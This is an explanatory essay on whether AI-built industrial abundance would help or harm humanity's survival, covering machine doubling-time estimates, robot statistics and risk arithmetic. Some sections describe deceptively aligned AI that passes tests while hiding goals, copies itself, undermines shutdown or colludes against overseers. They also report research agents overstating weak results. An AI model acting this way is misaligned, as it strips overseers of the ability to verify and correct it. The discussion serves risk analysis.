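# Would abundant AI-built machines make humanity more or less likely to survive the transition to advanced AI?

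## What the question asks

AI systems may one day design, build and run most of the world's machines, including the machines that make other machines. Production would then not be limited by the number of human workers, so goods could quickly become very cheap and machines very numerous. This could happen before anyone can reliably check whether the AI systems in charge are hiding goals of their own. People who study catastrophic risks from AI disagree about how this combination would affect humanity's chances of survival. Some think abundance would remove reasons for war and pay for protection against disasters, while others think it would fill the world with capable machines whose aims nobody could verify.

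Humanity's chance of survival with abundant AI-built machines is best compared with its chance in a world that has equally capable AI but where people still do most of the physical work. In that world, AI might design a power station, but human crews would pour the concrete. Comparing with a world that has no advanced AI would mix up the effects of the machines with the effects of the AI itself.

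### The world in question

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how such an economy could come about. Machines have long been taking over factory tasks, but they have always needed people to operate and repair them. A firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of workers, and the extra machines stand idle. That limit goes away if AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour. Industry could then mine the ore, make the parts, assemble the robots, build new factories and power plants, and produce the chips for the AI that controls the robots. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. It would probably start gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. Estimates of how long the stock of machines would later take to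 double range from days to years.

The other half of the premise concerns trust. Developers now correct AI systems largely by having people judge what the systems do and penalise what looks bad. As Forethought points out, this stops working once people can no longer notice or understand the bad behaviour, and there is no widely agreed replacement. Much of the worry about this subject would go away if people could reliably check an AI system's goals before self-building factories arrived.

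In late 2026 the two ingredients of the industrial half, AI and general-purpose robots, are at very different stages. AI is extremely strong at software and mathematics, in places stronger than any human expert. General-purpose robots are still few, and in early 2025 Forethought compared their all-round dexterity to that of a very drunk person, though it was improving fast. AI has not become easier to trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that since January 2025 models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight, which makes their abilities harder to evaluate. It is also unclear how quickly AI that is strong at software would lead to new mines and factories. In July the research institute Epoch AI complained in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about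 how difficult particular technologies would be to build, even with unlimited AI labour. A world of abundant AI-built machines is plausible enough to reason from, but nobody has shown that it is coming on any particular date.

### Survival, disempowerment and takeover

Survival here means only that humanity avoids extinction, so a war that killed half of humanity would still count as survival. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three outcomes that public debate tends to confuse: the death of every human being, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They stress that a global disaster does not by itself amount to extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group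 anywhere would survive.

Disempowerment means that people remain alive but can no longer decide what happens to them or recover that ability. It is counted separately because abundance does not protect against it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could be numerous and prosperous and still have lost all real say in what happens to them. Handing decisions to machines counts as disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to take them back.

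AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against the will of the people they were meant to serve. Official documents more often use the broader term "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the systems. In the active kind, AI systems get around human oversight or work against it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds and adds that people might also give up control deliberately by releasing highly independent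 systems. Takeover is the active kind, but the passive kind can also end in disempowerment, without any seizure of power.

Deceptive alignment could lead to takeover. An AI system is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training and tests while holding other goals, which it would act on once doing so was to its advantage. Forethought describes how such a system might reason that behaving well now will keep it in use, which will bring it power later. By the time people discovered the deception, the system might have made many copies of itself and compromised the means of shutting it down. Deceptive alignment might not lead to takeover, since the system might never find an opportunity. A takeover could also begin without deceptive alignment, if someone deliberately set a system against humanity.

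### Two kinds of abundance

"Abundance" can mean abundant goods, with food, housing, energy and medicine available to most people at very low cost. It can also mean abundant autonomous machines, a huge stock of robots, vehicles, factories and drones that act on an AI system's decisions without a person directing each step. In an industrial explosion the machines make the goods, so both would tend to grow together. Forethought imagines thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person who wants them.

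They need not grow together, though. A society could have AI design narrow, unintelligent equipment that people operate, and might still get a good share of the goods. The reverse case appears in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), a collection of scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all people. In one scenario, robots become the main producers and consumers. Solar panels for machines earn more than crops, so they replace farmland, and most people starve even though the economy is the largest in history. Forethought takes seriously a milder version, in which the new wealth goes to a few owners.

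This distinction matters because the hopeful arguments depend on the goods and the fearful ones on the machines. A state with all the energy it wants has less reason to fight over oil fields, whoever built its power plants. Controlling a fleet of robots might help a deceptive AI system a lot, while cheap bread would not help it. Both sides can therefore be right, and a policy could in principle pursue the goods while limiting the number or independence of the machines.

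### The two rival answers

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave the best-known version of the hopeful answer in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He argued that when resources grow by a few per cent a year, one side's gain is mostly the other side's loss. But if everyone can see a thousandfold increase coming, a fair share is worth almost as much to each side as the whole, and trying to grab the whole risks a conflict that could destroy the gains. Forethought adds that richer societies spend more on safety, in part because people become more willing to pay for a longer life as they get richer, and that these societies also seem to go to war less. This argument holds only if the wealth arrives before the worst dangers do.

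The fearful answer is that with more autonomous machines, more can go wrong, and sooner. An industrial base a thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many warheads. Uneven growth could upset the balance of power and tempt a leading state to attack while it still leads. If the AI that runs the machines is deceptively aligned, every new factory adds to the resources it could use. Forethought, which also makes the hopeful points, expects that for many years rapid technological progress will significantly raise the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet.

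In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler concedes that abundance changes motives without providing security, and he lists deceptive alignment among the real risks. He regards it as an engineering problem because he expects useful AI to consist of many separate systems that have bounded tasks and check one another, while people choose among the plans. Abundance does not determine whether AI will develop this way. If it does, a large stock of machines is much less alarming. But his assurance fails if a few systems with lasting goals of their own end up running everything, or if the separate systems learn to work together against their overseers.

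Differences in values probably explain little of the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI expressed by guests on a long-running interview podcast. It then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair first disagreed. About 40 per cent of these premises were causal claims, about 26 per cent were forecasts, and only 11 per cent were value judgements. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the study covered AI risk in general rather than the effects of abundant machines. Still, the results give some reason to examine the question one mechanism at a time.

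### Keeping count

A simple formula keeps the mechanisms in order:

S = (1 − w)(1 − m)(1 − b)

S is the probability that humanity survives the transition to advanced AI. The probability w is that of extinction through war, m through AI takeover, and b through anything else, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose, for illustration, that w is 1 per cent, m is 10 per cent and b is 2 per cent. Then S is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 87.3 per cent. If abundant machines halved w, S would rise to about 87.8 per cent. A rise in m from 10 to about 10.5 per cent would cancel that gain. With numbers like these, a large cut in a small risk can matter less than a slight increase in a large one, so the argument depends heavily on which risk is largest.

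Only takeovers that kill everyone count towards m. If takeover had a 20 per cent chance and half of takeovers ended in extinction, m would be 10 per cent, and the other 10 per cent would go into the separate count for disempowerment.

The length of the transition also matters. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year transition and about a 74 per cent chance of surviving a thirty-year one. Fast growth could therefore make each year more dangerous and still improve the overall chance of survival, if it shortened the transition enough.

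Multiplying the three factors requires care about what they mean. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on the prospects of civilisations, multiplies survival chances in the same way for any number of threats, assuming the threats are statistically independent. It also shows how little one can learn from the formula alone. If all one knows about each threat is that the chance of surviving it could be anything from zero to one, the overall chance of survival halves with each added threat, to one in eight for three threats and one in thirty-two for five. The result then depends on how many separate threats the danger is divided into. Estimates of w, m and b therefore have to come from evidence about mechanisms.

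War, takeover and pandemics are plainly not independent, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying separate chances of avoiding disaster as if they were. The product is exact, by the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities, if m means the chance of extinction through takeover given that war has not already caused extinction, and b means the chance of extinction from other causes given that neither war nor takeover has caused it. But changing one term can then change the others. *Gaussian process regression for survival data with competing risks* (2013) makes the general statistical point that when risks depend on each other, removing one changes the rate at which the others occur. For example, a treaty that prevented a great war would allow more worlds that are heavily armed and suspicious to continue, and m might be higher in those worlds than in the average one.

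Some disasters also fit more than one term. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies with their own mines and factories drift into armed conflict with governments, and one desperate company releases a lethal pathogen for which only its staff have a vaccine. This is a war, a pandemic and a result of self-sufficient industry. It is sensible to classify each case by the conflict or failure that set it off, which here means w. Their starvation scenario is harder to place, but it fits best under m, because people do try to regain control and the machines kill them. Several of these scenarios end with most or almost all people dead, but strictly speaking, a few survivors would leave S unchanged.

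Each way that abundant machines could affect survival acts first on one term. Faster replication, machines that can do without people, and a machine population too large to supervise could all raise m. Abundance could lower w by giving countries a reason for peace, but unequal growth could raise it by giving them a reason for war. Spending on safety lowers b most directly, through measures such as vaccines and clean indoor air, and could also lower m if some of it went into checking AI systems' actual goals. A change in one term can then affect another. For example, a government that fears a rival's growth may try to lower w by handing its defences to AI systems it has not had time to test, which raises m.

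## How fast AI-run industry could multiply

The faster AI-run machines multiply, the less time people would have to learn to supervise them. Governments could adapt gradually if the number of machines doubled only every few decades, but doubling every year would increase it about a thousandfold in ten years. The most detailed published estimates put the doubling time at about a year once machines can do all the physical work, with slower growth before that. These estimates apply only if AI can control robots as well as people control their own hands, and they don't measure how likely full automation is.

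### Why workers limit growth today

As long as machines need people to run them, investors have little reason to build factories they can't staff. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Little is left to add to the stock of machines, and physical output doubles only every few decades.

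Economists usually expect growth in rich countries to come from new ideas, because a limited workforce can keep producing more only if each worker produces more. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, points out that this reasoning stops applying once factories can build robots to replace workers. An economy could then grow by making more copies of the machines it already has, without new inventions. The robots could also pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

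No robot can do this yet. Binder expects such robots to follow from AI that can do every remote job, because those jobs already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. But remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not go, so these examples are little help in estimating what the work would cost.

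### Three stages of growth

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of AI-run industry into three stages. They expect this growth to start later and proceed more slowly than the growth in AI's own abilities. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run millions of copies of it, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

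In the first stage, which needs no new robots, human workers wear cameras and microphones while an AI system watches them and advises each one in real time. The AI also reorganises factories and coordinates large crews. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, a factor of three from running ordinary firms like the best firms, and a factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that output could rise this much within a few years. There is some evidence for the first two factors, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average and top firms about three times the average. But top firms may be ahead partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying these two gains could count the same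 advantage twice.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers. A group of factories could together make all the parts and machines needed to reproduce the group, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Many early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but factories designed for machines could use robots of other shapes.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data on how fast robot costs fall with experience, so they borrow from other industries. Across the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve, and they assume that halving the cost of robots would double the growth rate. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months.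 At that pace, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. Their full range of one to five doublings per halving of cost gives a total of two to ten years. They acknowledge that one type of equipment whose cost fell more slowly could slow overall growth.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build things from tiny components. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. From these rates, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that machines could double in days or weeks at the fastest. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies show that something physical can double in days, but they don't show that machines capable of building a steel mill could double that fast.

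Epoch AI would rather people choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long construction would take. The only public example it knows of is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build and that could double within weeks. Binder gets this speed largely by using very little material and designing the panels to last one year instead of twenty-five. A whole economy still might not grow as fast as its power supply, because robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels.

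### Two estimates of the starting speed

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robot factories would double at first, with today's physical technology. One compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year can reproduce itself in about a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give yearly output as $2.6 billion and physical capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures are far too low for the whole sector.

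The correct unit is trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts manufacturing output in 2022 at $2,684.5 billion, after subtracting the cost of inputs bought from other firms. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the capital at $5,464.2 billion. The mistake does not affect the estimate, because it made both numbers a thousand times too small, and capital divided by yearly output is still about two years. A summary table in the research note divides output by capital instead, but the worked example does the division correctly.

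Nearly half of this output is food, fuel, chemicals and other non-durable goods, which are mostly useless for equipping a factory. Leaving them out changes little. Durable goods make up $1,399.7 billion of the output and $2,653.9 billion of the capital, which gives a capital-to-output ratio of 1.9 years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten the doubling time from two years to about one, mainly because they think superhuman AI management could make factories two to four times as productive.

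Their other method starts from what a humanoid robot could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At $100,000 per robot, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories within weeks, when they now take one or two years. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to one to two years, and cheap AI engineers and managers bring it back down to about one year.

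Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. It also values the robot's work at $240,000, which holds only as long as human wages set the price of labour, and a large supply of robots would push that price down. Their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years" for the real world. One year is therefore a rough central guess, and the true starting speed could easily be half as fast.

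### The maximum growth rate

A calculation that tracks what industries physically need from one another avoids much of the problem with wages. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it puts everything it can back into growth. Each good has three uses in such an economy. Industries use some of it up as an input, some replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new equipment. If all industries grow at the same rate g, this gives

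x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements it needs, and K the equipment it must have. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g that the equation allows, and an economy can grow that fast only with a particular mix of industries. One with too many restaurants and too few machine shops would have to change its mix first.

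With only one industry, the equation becomes simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units of inputs and needs 0.6 units of capital, and that 10 per cent of the capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then

g = (1 − 0.5)/0.6 − 0.1 = 0.73

Out of every 100 units of output, 50 are left after paying for inputs. These can become capital that produces another 83 units a year, but wear reduces yearly output by 10, so the growth rate is 0.73 per year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, or 0.693/0.73, which is about 0.95 years. If people consumed half of what remained after inputs and repairs, growth would be half as fast and output would double in about 1.9 years.

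We can apply the same formula to the official manufacturing figures. Output minus inputs is 49 per cent of capital a year, and subtracting 10 per cent for wear leaves 39 per cent, which gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years.

Binder applies von Neumann's method to real industries using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder adds the cost of robots and computer chips to replace the workers, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Data from other rich countries give similar results. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not slow growth much. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years.

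In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed this method, used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That economy still had human workers, so his success only partly supports using the tables for an economy without them.

Consumption would slow growth without stopping it. If the automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the goods going to people. Raw materials other than oil would not be a serious obstacle, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output and most minerals are plentiful. Cheap oil reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

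Industry could also double in less than a year, because the production methods of 2017 suit an economy where labour is expensive. When Binder recalculated using existing or historical methods that suit cheap robot labour, the doubling time fell to between four and eight months. Firms would no longer need offices or driver's cabs, and they could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Some could return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne. Binder is confident about the savings from removing offices but less sure of the others.

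Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the comparison between factories and their output. Both estimates also use similar US government data and assume that AI can control the machines.

### A slow start

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services, but few of the machine tools that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder models how an economy could change its mix while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, since they start from a small base. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are large and need a lot of capital to expand.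 The table shows how many years utilities would need in this model, ignoring construction delays.

| Utilities' output compared with today | With today's operating hours | Running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction delays would add about a year and a half to the first doubling in the faster case, so it too would take about four years. Even if only 30 per cent of output went into investment, the first doubling would take less than seven years with delays of a year. The model assumes that a planner invests perfectly from the first day of full automation, which no real economy would do. But companies would probably have started building robots and power plants before then.

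These results cast doubt on the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed human workers. If electricity supply takes more than seven years to grow eightfold even with full automation, or about five in the most favourable case, better-organised human workers are unlikely to produce ten times as many physical goods within a few years. Workers might well become much more productive, but they would run short of power and equipment.

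The early growth would also do little for consumers. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Abundant machines would therefore probably arrive some years before abundant goods. This weakens the hopeful argument about survival, which depends on the goods arriving before the worst dangers.

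### Robots and factories in 2026

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number of industrial robots in operation rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million. At that rate it would double in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the total rose by only about 400,000 because roughly a third of the new robots replaced ones that went out of use. Doubling the total in a single year would require a net gain of 5 million.

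China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by an average of 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029. Buyers in the largest market are evidently not yet preparing for an industrial explosion, although such a forecast would probably miss a sudden jump in what robots can do.

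Humanoid robots are much rarer. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 by May 2025. They are already fairly cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Their usefulness is a bigger problem than their price. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* describes humanoid makers as under pressure to prove that their machines are efficient in real workplaces. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that production could reach 5 to 15 million a year by 2030, but only if demand rose extremely fast.

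Factories also still depend heavily on people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one robot for every 66 employees. Singapore, in second place, has 873, or about one for every eleven. These figures measure how many robots a country uses, but a factory with many robots may still stop within hours if its technicians go home.

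A better measure would be the number of people needed to keep the whole supply chain going, from mines and power stations to chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and Lee, a technology journalist, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the chain in detail and track how the number changes.

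### Hands, repairs and know-how

Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and multiply themselves if every human were gone. Self-sufficiency is harder to achieve than fast growth, and it matters for extinction because AI systems that still needed people could not survive killing them all. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

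Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly taken longer to spread than their early successes suggested. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at an American university and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not common. He also doubts that robot hands are close to matching human hands, which can sense an object and grip it without crushing it.

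Cotra suspects that poor software has limited robots more than poor hardware has. Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that factories could attach tools directly to robot arms. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps if the machines they operate had bigger knobs. Poor hands therefore seem more likely to delay automation than to prevent it.

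Repairs are a more serious worry. An economy growing at 0.7 a year has to add robots to keep up with growth and replace the ones that wear out. Under the growth formula, a robot that lasts ten years has a yearly cost of about 0.7 + 0.1, or 0.8 of its price. If it lasts one year, the cost is 1.7 times its price, about twice the ten-year robot's. A robot that lasts about seven weeks costs ten times as much as the ten-year robot, but Binder found that a tenfold cost would not slow growth much. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has failed. Scrapping the whole robot each time would be ruinous, but replacing the motor would cost far less. Poor durability would therefore be a severe obstacle mainly if robots broke down every few weeks and only people could repair them.

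Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person nearby to carry parts or fix breakdowns. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. At one task in a hundred, it could grow a hundredfold. Production could therefore double between four and seven times. The calculation assumes that workers can retrain and go where industry needs them, and Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs someone there. Even so, Lee's view of robots is compatible with an industrial explosion that still depends on people.

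Lee's point about know-how applies more to self-sufficiency than to growth. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Much of the knowledge about particular machines is known only to the people who run them. Cotra replies that companies will have strong financial reasons to train AI on those jobs, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by experiment. During an industrial explosion, the experts would still be there to teach the AI, so this problem should be easier than in Lee's example.

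The dispute about timing is also narrower than the forecasts make it seem. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. A stock of 10,000 robots that doubled every year would reach 100 million in about thirteen years, which is within his range. In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years, but only because a huge share of investment moves into heavy industry.

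Cotra would forecast a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years. Lee would forecast a shorter one if humanoid robots quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair.

### Chip factories, power lines and permits

Chip factories could limit growth even if chips remained a small part of its cost. Cotra says that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips. Binder finds that tenfold higher costs would hardly matter, but delays could still limit growth, because spending more does not always avoid a delay when only a few firms know how to build the equipment.

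Electricity raises the same problem. A technology company can build a data centre in about 18 to 24 months, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, but high-voltage power lines routinely take seven to ten years or more. Much of that time goes into permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits. Large transformers take another two to four years to arrive. Robots could speed up construction, and new factories could stand next to their own power plants, but robots would not speed up court decisions.

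Adding a delay to the one-industry example shows how much this could matter. If new capital starts working only L years after the economy has paid for it, the growth rate becomes

g = (0.5/0.6)e^(−gL) − 0.1

A one-year delay raises the doubling time from 0.95 to about 1.6 years, and a four-year delay for all capital raises it to about three years. The fast growth Binder describes therefore depends on robots and governments making construction quicker than it usually is today.

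Governments could also forbid or limit self-building factories. Binder doubts that this would last, because a country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than those that did not. In a simple version of the transition model, investing even 0.1 per cent of national income in robot factories would double total output in about twelve years, compared with about five years at 13 per cent. In an interview for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder argued that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that only make production more expensive, but a cap on the number of autonomous factories would limit growth directly. A cap might also be easier to enforce than Binder suggests, as long as only a few factories make advanced chips.

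The most defensible estimate is that a fully automated economy with today's physical technology would double every one to three years, after a first doubling that takes about four years or longer. Better technology could shorten the doubling time, while strict limits or a lasting need for human repair crews could make it much longer. Even with a doubling time of three years, the stock of machines would grow about tenfold in a decade.

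## Solving engineering before solving deception

If the stock of machines could grow tenfold in a decade, people would have only a few years to find out whether the AI systems in charge had hidden goals. AI will probably be able to start that growth before anyone knows how to detect hidden goals. People can usually check the results of engineering, but a deceptive system would behave as well in a test as an honest one.

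### Why engineering is easier to check

Engineers can check a bridge by parking loaded lorries on it and measuring how far it bends. The bridge bends by the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. Engineers can also compare a chip's outputs with the correct answers, and a computer program can check a mathematical proof line by line.

AI is also easier to train on tasks with checkable results. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets an AI system attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the system so that it more often does whatever scored well. This works best when accurate scores are easy to get. Automatic tests can score code in seconds, but nobody has an equally good way to score wise judgement or sincere motives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between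 its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

Some of their evidence comes from an experiment that the three helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, more credit for experiments, and full access to the web. The people who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts found, but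 the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing the same research.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had done the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, repeating one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The gap was probably real in mid-2026, though it could narrow quickly.

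Some engineering is slow to check. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. A bridge can pass its load test and fail from metal fatigue decades later. Ordinary tests are also designed to find accidental flaws, so they could miss one that a deceptive AI designer had hidden.

Hidden goals are harder to check, because the system under test may recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is deceptive, that an honest system always passes, and that a deceptive one gives itself away in 5 per cent of tests. After n clean tests, the chance that the system is deceptive is

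P = 0.1(0.95)^n / (0.1(0.95)^n + 0.9)

Ten clean tests bring this down from 10 to about 6 per cent. If a more careful system gave itself away only once in a thousand tests, ten clean tests would bring it down to 9.9 per cent. If the system could always tell a test from real use, the figure would stay at 10 per cent however many tests it passed.

Developers also can't safely test AI systems in the situations that matter most, those in which a system could really succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these "dangerous inputs". An engineer can load a sample beam until it breaks, but a developer can't safely give an AI system real control of an army to see what it does.

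### Bostrom's argument about order

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether humanity should speed up or delay superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. He thought advanced nanotechnology seriously threatened the survival of intelligent life because people could use it in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. If superintelligence came first and turned out well, it could help prevent the misuse of nanotechnology. Delay would not avoid the risk from superintelligence, because someone would probably build it eventually. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to develop superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care.

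Suppose that powerful manufacturing has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent chance. If powerful manufacturing comes first, humanity faces both risks, and its chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80 per cent, assuming that a well-behaved superintelligence removes the danger from manufacturing entirely.

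The machines-first order can still be better if it makes superintelligence safer when it comes. Let r be the risk from the machines and a the risk from superintelligence if it comes first. Machines-first gives the better chance of survival only if it brings the later risk from superintelligence below

(a − r)/(1 − r)

With the numbers above, this is 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8 per cent. The years with the machines would have to remove about a fifth of the risk from superintelligence to make up for their own danger. If manufacturing were as dangerous as superintelligence, even removing all of the later risk would only make the two orders equally safe.

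A longer gap between the two technologies would give safety researchers more time, but it would also expose humanity to the machines' dangers for longer. In the table, the machines bring an assumed 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year until superintelligence arrives.

| Years between machines and superintelligence | Total risk from machines | Risk from superintelligence must fall from 20 per cent to below |
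|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 per cent | 15.9 per cent |
| 20 | 9.5 per cent | 11.6 per cent |
| 40 | 18.2 per cent | 2.2 per cent |

Bostrom returned to the question of order in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book, he considered what would happen if computer emulations of human brains arrived before other kinds of advanced AI. The later transition to AI might then be safer, because AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had many fast emulations, and overseers closer to AI in ability would find it easier to control. But he found it unclear whether emulation would reduce the total risk once he counted the second transition. Factories would offer fewer of these advantages. A society with a thousand times as many robots would be much richer and could pay for more safety research, but its human overseers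 would be no smarter.

*Superintelligence 27* also includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thinks Bostrom may underrate dangers other than AI. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something may usually stop civilisations from getting that far. AI takeover is unlikely to be the cause, because an AI that took over would probably spread through space just as visibly. Other dangers would then deserve more weight, which would raise r and strengthen the case for superintelligence first. But humanity could already be past the obstacle, for example if life hardly ever begins, and an AI could destroy a civilisation without going on to colonise space. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore a weak reason to raise the 5 per cent.

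Bostrom's argument applies poorly when AI itself builds the machines. It assumes that people could develop powerful manufacturing without advanced AI and face the dangers of each separately. In an industrial explosion, AI would have to run the factories from early on, so the risk from AI would begin before the machines multiplied. Developing superintelligence first would also be risky, because it can protect humanity from dangerous machines only if it has good goals, and people would not yet know how to check whether it does.

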